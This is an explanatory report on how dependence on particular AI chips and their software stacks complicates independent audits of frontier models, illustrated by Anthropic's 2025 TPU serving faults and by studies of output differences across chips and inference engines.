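# Chip and software lock-in as a barrier to independent audits of AI models

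## How models depend on chips and software, and what an audit does

A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for calculating with them. The developer sets the weights by training. To run the model, a computer multiplies the weights with numbers that represent the input, using accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Others include Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Each comes with its own software, and code tuned for one seldom runs well on another without further work. A chip and all the software needed to run a model on it make up a stack. Lock-in occurs when moving a model or tool from one stack to another takes enough work or money to deter the move.

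Auditors are people or organisations outside the developer who test its models or check its claims about them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to examine computing hardware as well as software and governance. Lock-in could obstruct this work, because an auditor might have full permission to examine a model but lack the hardware or code needed to run it. The extent of this problem depends on which layers of the stack an audit has to examine.

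### One multiplication on three chips

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. In PyTorch, the framework (the software library for writing models) that most researchers use, the instruction is `torch.matmul(A, B)`. In JAX, Google's framework, it is `jnp.matmul(A, B)`. Both lines state only the mathematics. Each entry of the result is a sum of products,

c_ij = a_i1·b_1j + a_i2·b_2j + … + a_iK·b_Kj,

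where K often runs into the thousands. Neither line settles how the chip should divide the work, or in what order it should add the K products. The lower layers decide that.

On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch normally passes matrix multiplication to cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed-source library of ready-made kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on an accelerator. The kernel for matrix multiplication cuts the matrices into tiles that fit in the fast memory next to the arithmetic units, multiplies pairs of tiles on circuits called tensor cores, and adds up the partial results. Programmers who want a different kernel can assemble one from CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source library of kernel parts, or write one in Triton, an open-source language from OpenAI. Nvidia's *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* explains that Triton's compiler produces PTX,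 a generic instruction set for Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's tools then translate PTX into instructions for the particular chip. *Intro to CUDA Tile* (2026), a slide deck, shows a newer route alongside PTX, in which the programmer describes operations on whole tiles. Nvidia has published the code for this route's intermediate language, *CUDA Tile IR*, under an open-source licence, but running a program written in it still requires an Nvidia GPU, an Nvidia driver and the toolkit for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary platform for programming its chips.

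Frameworks compile models for TPUs with XLA, an open-source compiler that also supports other chips. According to OpenXLA's *XLA architecture*, the framework first writes the model as a graph, using a shared set of operations called StableHLO. XLA simplifies the graph in ways that suit any chip, dropping repeated calculations, merging neighbouring operations and planning memory use. It then converts the graph to an internal form, HLO, and passes it to a backend, the part of the compiler that produces code for one kind of chip. *Google TPUs Series*, a set of slides on the hardware, places the boundary between portable and chip-specific code at HLO. XLA includes backends for ordinary processors and GPUs. For TPUs, OpenXLA lists a plug-in called libTPU, which Google has long distributed as a compiled binary without source code. Programmers can also write TPU kernels by hand in Pallas, a part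 of JAX.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, supplies a software kit called Neuron for its Trainium chips. Neuron includes TorchNeuron, in public beta since October 2026, which lets ordinary PyTorch code run directly on the chip (AWS, 2026). TorchNeuron relies on a graph compiler and a library of kernels written in NKI, Amazon's own kernel language. It is a little unclear how much of this software is open. AWS's product page calls the NKI compiler and the driver fully open source, but neither appears in *Neuron Open Source Repositories and Contribution*, AWS's list of the repositories that take outside contributions. The graph compiler is not on that list or among the components the product page calls open source.

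| Layer | Nvidia GPU | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch and JAX: open | JAX, or PyTorch through a bridge: open | PyTorch through TorchNeuron, or JAX: open |
| Compiler | Triton and XLA: open; last step to machine code: proprietary | XLA as far as HLO: open; TPU backend: binary only | Graph compiler: no public source listed; NKI compiler: open, according to AWS |
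| Kernels | cuBLAS: closed; CUTLASS: open | Pallas: open | NKI Library: open |
| Chip design | Proprietary | Proprietary | Proprietary |

In all three columns, the top layers are generally open and those nearest the hardware are closed. Nvidia adds legal restrictions to the technical ones. Its *EULA* (2026) for the CUDA toolkit lets developers use the toolkit to write applications only for systems with Nvidia GPUs. It also bans reverse engineering the toolkit, and bans decompiling its output to translate it for another maker's hardware. A tool described in Nvidia's *CUDA Binary Utilities* still makes compiled code partly readable by printing the assembly instructions of each kernel in a file. An auditor could therefore see what a developer's own kernel does on the chip, but the EULA would prohibit reverse engineering cuBLAS.

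### Where lock-in comes from

Source code can be open to everyone and still be useful on only one make of chip, as with CUTLASS. Thakkar (2025), in *The Present and Future of CUTLASS Tensor Core Programming*, counted more than four million downloads a month and listed FlashAttention 2 and 3 and DeepSeek's kernels as work built on it. FlashAttention is a fast way to compute attention, the step in which a model relates the words of a text to one another. Anybody may read and change these kernels, but they were written for Nvidia's tensor cores, so a team that moves to other chips needs a substitute for each kernel it uses.

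Chip makers write substitutes, but often have to do so model by model. The October 2026 release of Neuron added 25 experimental kernels, including some for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5, and a folder of kernels that AWS had tuned for Gemma 4 and gpt-oss. A model with an unusual design may therefore run fast on one chip months before it does on another, though it can often run on slower, generic code in the meantime. XLA's developers hope to make much of this hand-tuning unnecessary by having the compiler automatically merge simple operations into fast ones, so that most models could run unmodified on a new chip. But an XLA backend may replace an operation it recognises with a call to an optimised library, in which case the portable code still relies on chip-specific code.

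Large models also depend on the code that passes data between chips. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each needs two terabytes, far more memory than a single accelerator has. Engineers therefore split each large matrix across many chips, which compute their shares and exchange partial sums. Nvidia GPUs use the NCCL library for these exchanges, and AMD GPUs use RCCL. TPUs have their own interconnect, and the XLA compiler handles much of the splitting. A plan that splits a model well across eight Nvidia GPUs may need to change for a TPU pod, where the links between chips differ in layout and speed.

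Engineers' habits also contribute to lock-in. Tunguz (2026), in *State of PyTorch Hardware Acceleration*, rated four kinds of hardware by how often a senior engineer can use PyTorch in the normal way without surprises, and concluded that PyTorch runs on several makes of chip but remains "CUDA-first" in daily operation. The ratings are one engineer's judgement, not direct measurements, but they reflect specific problems. On a TPU, for example, a change in the shape of the input can force the compiler to start again, and printing an intermediate value can stall the program. Engineers who have spent years on Nvidia hardware have to learn these behaviours when they switch. AI agents are now taking over some of this work. Since August 2026, AWS has offered instructions that a coding agent can use to adapt a model from Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, to AWS's Trainium chips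 from start to finish.

The last source of lock-in is commercial. Anyone who can pay can buy Nvidia GPUs, and many clouds rent them out. For years, the only way to use a TPU was to rent it from Google. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reported that Google made its first deliveries to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026 but kept most of its chips for itself or its cloud. One outside location is Meta's data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*). Oracle will be the first rival cloud to offer TPUs, in 2027, according to Hale (2026), in *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*. Trainium has been available only inside AWS, but Amazon plans to sell it directly from late 2027 (TechSpot, *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers*,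 2026). For now, an auditor who wanted to test one of Google's models on the kind of chip Google uses would most likely have to rent that chip from Google.

### Why two chips give slightly different answers

Even if an auditor overcomes these obstacles and runs the same weights on a different chip, the results will probably not match digit for digit, because computers round the numbers they calculate.

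A common number format in AI is bfloat16, which has 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Counting the leading 1 that the format takes for granted, this leaves eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 the available numbers are then two apart: 256, 258, 260 and so on. There is no 257. A computer that adds 1 to 256 lands exactly halfway between two neighbours, and the usual rule for ties picks the one whose last binary digit is zero, here 256. It follows that

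(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256,

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258.

The order of addition has changed the answer. Real kernels typically multiply in bfloat16 but keep the running total in 32 bits, which gives about seven decimal digits of precision, and round to bfloat16 at the end. This makes the error much smaller, but the order of addition can still change the result.

A kernel that works in tiles of 128 computes the sum of K products by adding up the first 128, then the next 128, and combining the totals. With tiles of 64, the products are grouped differently, so the last digit may differ. The best tile size depends on a chip's memory and the shape of its matrix unit, so kernels for different chips rarely add in the same order. Two kernels on the same chip can also give different results. In a forum thread titled *Floating point precision differences when using torch.matmul on matrix transpose*,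 a user multiplied the same values twice, once with a matrix stored directly and once with its transpose, and got −28.0955677 and −28.0955658. A reply suggested that the memory layout had led PyTorch to choose a different kernel. PyTorch's developers don't promise bit-for-bit identical results across platforms, or even across successive PyTorch releases.

Updates can also change the arithmetic deliberately. In October 2026 AWS switched the default number format of two Trainium kernels from one 8-bit type to another and warned that this "alters numerics without raising an error". The new type has three fraction bits instead of two. Ignoring the scaling factors that such kernels apply, it can store 9 exactly, while the old type rounded it to 8.

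In a language model, these differences, known as numerical noise, usually don't affect the text. The model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a change in the seventh digit matters only if the top two scores are nearly equal. If their order flips, the new token becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so the rest of the text can differ too. An auditor who sees two different answers must then work out whether noise caused the difference or the models differ.

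### Three kinds of access

An auditor's options depend on how much of the model the developer lets them see. With black-box access, auditors send in prompts and read the outputs. They can measure the model's capabilities, try to bypass its safeguards and look for harmful tendencies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least this level of access, partly because black-box tests do not depend on a system's inner workings. A developer can extend black-box access without showing any internals, for example by including a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse requests, or the model's raw reasoning text. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that black-box tests have limited coverage. No one can try more than a small fraction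 of all possible prompts, so the results depend heavily on the auditor's skill in choosing them.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, most often the probabilities it assigns to its tokens. If a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, an auditor who sees only outputs needs tens of thousands of queries to estimate the rate. With token probabilities, the auditor can feed in that answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it, to calculate the rate in a single pass. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access. This brief extra training can bring out abilities the model does not normally show.

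White-box access covers a model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (how much the output would change if a weight or activation changed slightly). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need this access to mount stronger attacks on a model and to interpret how it produces its outputs. Developers worry about theft, and broader access increases what a leak could expose. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) therefore matches each type of access to its security risks.

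A developer can give an auditor white-box access without handing over a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues note that the developer can offer many of the same functions through a programming interface (API), or on its own premises, while the weights stay on its servers. This matters a great deal for lock-in, because an auditor with a copy has to make the model run on whatever chips the auditor can get, while an auditor working on the developer's machines has to make the audit tools run there.

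### Four audit tasks

The most common audit task is running an evaluation. Hurel and colleagues list tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, tests for tendencies such as deception, attempts to defeat safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out harmful tasks. All of these barely depend on the auditor's chips and software when done through an API, because the developer's servers run the model and an ordinary laptop can send the text and score the replies. An auditor who has only the downloaded weights needs the whole stack: accelerators with enough memory, an inference engine (the software that serves a trained model) that supports the model's design, and kernels for its operations and number formats.

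To reproduce a published result, an auditor needs the same version of the model, which is why Charnock and colleagues stress continued access to a model after its developer has replaced it. The auditor also needs the same prompts, settings, tools and scoring rules. How much the chips and software matter depends on how closely the results must match. Even with identical weights, a different chip or software version can change a few tokens, which may have little effect on an average score over a thousand questions but would prevent a word-for-word match of one long answer. Reproducing the training would be far harder, because the auditor would need the data and the training code, and either the developer's kind of hardware or a port, a version of the code adapted to another chip.

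To inspect a model's internals, an auditor has to read values from the middle of the computation, which compilers can make harder. XLA saves memory by merging operations and eliminating many of the buffers that would hold intermediate results, so an activation the auditor wants to record may never exist as a separate array unless the program is written to output it. PyTorch's eager mode makes this easier because it runs operations one by one, and AWS recommends it on Trainium for research and debugging. An auditor who needs gradients faces another difficulty. A kernel written only to serve a model computes just the forward direction, so the auditor needs a matching backward kernel or a slower general-purpose path. These difficulties arise wherever the weights are, but an auditor on the developer's own system can at least start from code that already runs.

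An auditor may also need to verify what a developer ran on a machine the auditor doesn't control, for instance to confirm that the model served to the public is the one the auditors tested. One method is recomputation, in which the auditor repeats part of the run with the same weights and inputs and compares the results. The auditor has to set a tolerance for numerical noise. If it is too tight, an honest developer using different chips fails the check, and if it is too loose, a slightly altered model could pass. The alternative is a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that can prove which code it ran while hiding the data from the machine's owner. The auditor then doesn't have to repeat the run, but this method works only on chips with the feature built in, and the auditor has to trust the chipmaker's design.

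## Anthropic's 2025 faults: one model on three kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude, its family of models, on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It sells access through its own API and two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults in this system made some of Claude's answers worse, and Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail. Two of the faults occurred only on TPUs. The third was a routing error that Anthropic did not link to any particular chip.

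### Three overlapping faults

The routing error began on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. According to Anthropic, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and it reached Bedrock, the last platform, by 18 September.

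The second fault came from a configuration error that Anthropic introduced on its TPU servers on 25 August. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters mid-answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, for 56.5 hours according to an earlier notice that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) cited. It affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

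The third fault also began with an update to the TPU servers, on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). New code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden bug in the XLA compiler. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the update for that model on 4 September. It reversed the update for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints matched the bug. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the update there too, as a precaution.

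Anthropic didn't publish the share of traffic that either TPU fault affected. Neither fault reached Bedrock or Vertex AI, so an auditor who tested Claude through those clouds could not have seen them. The public incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), would not have helped much either, because on 9 September it listed Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as the models with the compiler fault and did not add Opus 3 until 12 September.

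### How the most probable token disappeared

Claude draws each new token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. Most tokens would be nonsense in a given place, so Anthropic limits the draw with top-p sampling. The software sorts the tokens from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities until the total reaches a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999. It then draws only from those tokens. If the threshold is 0.99 and five tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.045 and 0.005, the total passes the threshold at the fourth token, so the fifth is excluded.

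Sorting is awkward on TPUs because Anthropic splits each model across dozens of chips or more, which have to exchange data to agree on an order. Top-k selection shortens the job by picking out only the k most probable tokens. Anthropic used an approximate version, which runs faster but may make mistakes among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter. A mistake at the top matters a lot. If the first token in the example vanished and the next three remained, the second token's chance would rise from about 0.25 to

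0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10 + 0.045) ≈ 0.63,

and the model's first choice could never appear, even though the model had calculated every probability correctly.

Anthropic had found a similar fault in December 2024. Its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose that token. The cause was a mismatch in number formats. Claude computes its token probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in 32 bits, so by default XLA may run some steps in 32 bits to save time. Two steps that should agree on the top token can then use slightly different values.

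A simplified example with invented figures shows how rounding could cause the most probable token to be dropped. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart, so a probability of 0.6012 rounds to about 0.6016. Suppose one step records 0.6016 as the maximum, and a later step, working in 32 bits, keeps only tokens with at least that probability. The later step still has the top token at 0.6012, so it discards it.

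In December Anthropic added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers traced the problem to the XLA setting, which had been working as designed, and rewrote the sampling code so that the precisions matched. This seemed to fix the root cause, so they also removed the workaround. But the workaround had been accidentally hiding a separate bug that made approximate top-k return completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together).

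The bug was hard to diagnose. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually reduced the problem to a short program, which gave the right answer on an ordinary processor, and sent it to Google's XLA engineers. An outsider with a rented TPU could have run such a program, but could not have looked up the cause in the TPU compiler's source code. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, has urged Google to publish that code.

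Besides working with Google on the compiler, Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with exact top-k, which slowed the model much less than it once had. It also moved some other operations to 32-bit precision. The repair slightly changed which tokens pass the top-p threshold, and Anthropic told users they might want to adjust that setting. An auditor comparing Claude's outputs before and after the repair would therefore have found a small difference even if the fault had never affected their requests.

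### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the model by hand, and the change goes to a small group of servers or users first. None of this caught the faults. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so an answer with one bad token could still score as correct. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, and the complaints they saw described different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

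Anthropic also blamed its reliance on noisy evaluations, and a rough calculation shows how noise can hide such a fault. Suppose a model usually gets 80% of a 1,000-question test right, and misrouting a request makes a correct answer ten percentage points less likely. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.08 points, while chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points from one run to the next. Even in the worst hour, the expected fall would have been only 1.6 points.

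After the faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of a model from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process, and promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks of individual functions. For top-k, such a test could compare the approximate answer with the exact one at many batch sizes. This seems a more direct way to find such a bug than a benchmark, although a test of one function in isolation might miss a bug that depends on the surrounding operations.

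Users' complaints have remained an important signal. Anthropic later lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code after its own tests showed only a slight loss of intelligence, and users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. The change was a deliberate product decision unrelated to chips, but the internal tests had again not predicted what users would notice.

### What an outsider could have detected

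API users can't see which chip produced an answer, so anyone who audited Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API in August 2025 was sampling an unknown mixture of chips and software. In 2024, after similar complaints about Claude 3, Jason Clinton of Anthropic had said that every server loaded the same model file and ran "exactly the same software", as Willison recorded. The software can't be identical across three kinds of chip, even if the weights are.

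The stray Thai and Chinese characters would have been the easiest symptom to catch. An auditor could have sent thousands of English prompts and counted the answers that contained other scripts. The symptoms of the other two faults were subtler, and to find them an auditor would have had to compare Claude's outputs with a reference.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to do this. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from two sources and counts how many positions match in each pair of answers. From these counts the test estimates a distance:

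distance = (average match within A) + (average match within B) − 2 × (average match between A and B).

If A and B serve the same model, the distance should be close to zero. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it caught a typical altered model about three times in four. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits. The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, probably the alteration most like a change of chip.

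Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The company did not see the results before publication.) This design suits open-weight models, because anyone can run the published weights to get a reference. The later test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also suits them, because it compares an API with an authentic copy on the auditor's own machine. For Claude, an outsider can only compare the API with its own past answers, or with another service that sells the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used official APIs as the reference for unofficial resellers, and warned that passing the test does not certify that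 a reseller is serving the model faithfully. The official API could also be faulty, as Anthropic's was.

Newer methods are cheap enough to run all the time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, against $146 for model equality testing. Over more than four months, it flagged 37 suspected changes among 189 API endpoints. But only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the test needs. Anthropic was not among the ten providers monitored.

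Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for probabilities by searching for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. Such prompts are extremely sensitive at low temperature. If a small change to the model raises one token's score by δ, then at temperature T that token's share of the answers moves from one half to

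1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T)).

With δ = 0.05, the share is 51% at a temperature of 1 and more than 99% at a temperature of 0.01. The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, using five prompts and three samples of each per day, and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had replaced one Mistral model with another. The team's main survey left out endpoints that cost more than an average of $0.50 per million tokens, which excludes models priced like GPT-4.1.

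It is doubtful that any of these tests would have caught the routing error. If a fraction f of requests goes to faulty servers, the auditor samples from

(1 − f) × normal distribution + f × faulty distribution.

Total variation, the measure that the 2026 method uses, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Here it can't exceed f, so it would have been at most 0.16 even in the worst hour, well below the 0.5 at which the team reported a change. Model equality testing uses a squared distance, which scales with f², so at 16% it is about a fortieth of its full size. The TPU faults might have been easier to find if they affected a larger share of requests, but outsiders can't tell without figures from Anthropic. Moving healthy traffic from GPUs to TPUs also changes the mixture, which could cause false alarms.

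### Finding out which chip answered

An auditor could try to infer the chip from the model's answers. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on the small numerical differences between GPUs. With access to the model's weights, they identified the GPU with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. Without the weights, their results were up to three times better than guessing. They didn't test TPUs or Trainium. The method also needs sample outputs from every candidate chip, which an outsider can't easily get for Claude.

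It would be simpler for developers to disclose the hardware. Anthropic has named its three platforms, but the postmortem does not give the split of traffic between them. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four smaller providers about suspected changes to their systems in 2025, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. In 2024, only two of the nine companies that Gao and colleagues audited disclosed optimisations that could alter a model's outputs. It is unclear whether any large developer now tells customers which kind of chip handled a particular request.

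An auditor who had Claude's weights and ran them on Nvidia GPUs would have missed both chip-related faults, because they came from the TPU software. Reproducing the compiler fault would have required a TPU, Anthropic's sampling code, the right compiler version and a batch size that triggered the bug. If each API response had been labelled with the chip and software version, an auditor could have compared TPU answers with GPU answers without any of these.

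## Does a model behave the same on different chips?

Software for one kind of chip caused two of Anthropic's technical faults in 2025. An auditor who runs a model on different hardware from the developer's may never encounter such a bug, but still needs to know how much the outputs of the same weights differ between chips when there is no serious bug. Since 2025, several research groups have measured this for single PyTorch operations, whole language models, and one complete JAX program.

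### Random models on five makes of chip

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared more makes of chip than anyone else discussed here. They collected about 4,000 real PyTorch models, mostly from Hugging Face, and recorded the operators each one used. An operator is one basic step, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication. A program then cut random pieces out of these models and joined them into new ones of about 1,000 operators each, sometimes swapping an operator for a similar one. The researchers ran 100,000 of these synthetic models on five chips, with the same random inputs. They treated two outputs as equal if every number a from one chip and its counterpart b from the Nvidia chip satisfied

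|a − b| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |b|.

For a value of 1, this allows a difference of 0.0006, which is loose enough to ignore most ordinary rounding in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Operators the chip accelerates | Models whose output agreed with Nvidia's | Models that failed to compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 488 | baseline | under 0.1% |
| AMD MI300X | 488 | 99.8% | under 0.1% |
| Intel Max 1100 | 449 | 99.6% | 0.1% |
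| Huawei Ascend 910B | 407 | 94.9% | 1.9% |
| Apple M4 Pro | 332 | 85.9% | 2.2% |

The agreement rates cover the 87,840 models that ran on all five chips. The compilation failures are from TorchDynamo, PyTorch's newer compiler, and cover the 77,291 models that agreed on all five chips without compilation. On each chip, an older and simpler PyTorch compiler failed on fewer than 0.1% of models.

By these counts, Huawei's chip accelerates 17% fewer operators than Nvidia's, and Apple's accelerates 32% fewer. More than 10% of the synthetic models failed on those two platforms because of an unsupported operator. Both lack operators for quantized models, fast attention, and some of the calculations used in training. An auditor with only this hardware would have to rewrite the affected parts of a model or run them on the CPU. PyTorch sometimes switches to the CPU without warning, which can slow the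 model a great deal.

Wen and colleagues examined a sample of the mismatched outputs by hand and found that many were caused by bugs. They found 13 faulty operators on Huawei's chip and 11 on Apple's. Apple's version of padding, which adds elements around the edge of an array, overwrote existing data with garbage once the padding passed a certain size. Other mismatches arose from invalid numbers. A calculation that returned "not a number" on Nvidia's chip could return infinity on AMD's or Intel's, and a routine change of an array's shape could turn "not a number" into zero on Apple's. Some operators also depend on the order in which parallel steps finish. One of these gave the same result in 10,000 runs on Nvidia's chip and three different results on AMD's. Other operations have no defined answer, so each maker picks its own. When a program divides a whole number by zero, Nvidia's chip returns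 the largest 32-bit number, Apple's returns zero, and AMD's returns the original number plus one.

Two of the findings matter especially for white-box audits. Most of the faulty operators on Huawei's chip compute gradients, so an auditor who needs gradients is more likely to hit a fault there than one who only generates text. About 1.1% of the compiled models on Huawei's and Apple's chips gave clearly different outputs from the same models in eager mode. An auditor who suspects a compiler can compare the compiled model's outputs with those from eager mode on the same chip.

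AMD's chip agreed best with Nvidia's, but it reported about 1,700 fewer errors for reading outside an array than Nvidia's did. Many of the models that should have stopped kept running and produced plausible numbers, a weakness that an agreement rate can't show.

These rates do not predict how often a deployed language model would go wrong. Random splicing and random inputs produce divisions by zero and invalid numbers that a trained model normally avoids. Language models also mostly repeat a small set of operators that chip makers have strong reasons to test. Each synthetic model ran on a single chip, while a frontier model needs many. The researchers did not test TPUs or Trainium, and they used 2025 software, so chip makers have probably fixed some of the bugs since.

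### Language models on Nvidia, AMD and Intel

Almost all the raw values that a real language model computes can differ between chips, yet its scores stay nearly the same. Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, ran four open models on an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI210. For Jais, a model with eight billion weights, fewer than one in ten of the raw values for the next token were identical on the two chips. Still, 93.5% of its complete answers matched word for word, partly because they averaged only 12.5 tokens. OLMoE wrote 1,024 tokens each time, and only about a third of its answers matched. One source of the mismatch was the order in which each maker's matrix circuits add up products, which the usual framework settings do not control. When the researchers added the products one at a time in a fixed order, all 15,552 results of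 a test multiplication agreed exactly.

A much larger test by Roig (2026), reported in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, found little effect on scores. Roig, of the company Kamiwaza AI, asked 35 open models questions about documents, using the vLLM inference engine on every platform. Seven large models ran on both Nvidia H200 and AMD MI300X chips at temperature zero, eight times each. Their accuracy differed between the two makes by 0.24 to 0.94 percentage points, averaging 0.58. Results on Intel's Gaudi 3 were similarly close. The rate at which models invented answers differed more, by up to 2.58 points for Qwen3 235B, but that model's rates also differed by 2.38 points between two servers with the same Nvidia chips.

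DeepSeek V3.1 was the exception, scoring two to three points higher on the Nvidia chips at one input length. Roig suspects the inference engine caused the difference, because the Nvidia servers ran a version of vLLM about two months newer than the one on the AMD servers.

### One model in six inference engines

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested the effect of the engine directly. They ran five open models, with 4 to 30 billion weights, in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, and used Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. They kept the weights, 16-bit number format, prompts and chip the same across engines and set the temperature to zero. Each engine handled one request at a time, so that other requests could not influence the arithmetic. Most of the tests ran on an Nvidia H100, and the researchers repeated some on an Nvidia L40,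 which has a different design.

GSM8K, one of their four benchmarks, consists of 1,319 school-level maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B got these percentages of them right:

| Engine | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia L40 |
|---|---|---|
| transformers | 84.23 | 83.93 |
| llama.cpp | 84.15 | 84.00 |
| LMDeploy | 84.53 | 84.76 |
| SGLang | 84.23 | 83.62 |
| vLLM | 83.85 | 84.08 |
| Ollama | 74.30 | 73.31 |

On the L40, the engines' scores span 11.45 points. Without Ollama, the range is 1.14 points (15 questions) on the L40 and 0.68 points (nine questions) on the H100. No engine's score changed by more than a point between the two GPUs.

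Two of Ollama's defaults explain most of its low score. The researchers gave every engine a finished prompt and set Ollama to use it unchanged, but Ollama still added a start-of-text token to the front. The prompt already began with one, so the model received two. Removing the extra token raised the score on the H100 from 74.30% to 82.64%.

Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Such penalties usually divide a positive score by the penalty, so a token with a score of 22 drops to 20, below a token with a score of 21. A model solving a maths problem has to repeat numbers from the question, and the penalty can push it towards a wrong number. Switching the penalty off raised the model's score by 1.67 points. The researchers changed one default at a time, so the effect of changing both is uncertain, but the two gains add up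 to about the whole gap.

The largest difference in the study comes mostly from the same defaults. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, scored 78.47% on GSM8K in transformers and 61.87% in Ollama. Here the penalty lowered the score more (11.67 points) than the extra token did (7.35 points). LMDeploy also inserted an extra start token for this model and scored 4.70 points lower. The other four engines scored within 0.23 points of each other on the H100 and within 0.91 on the L40.

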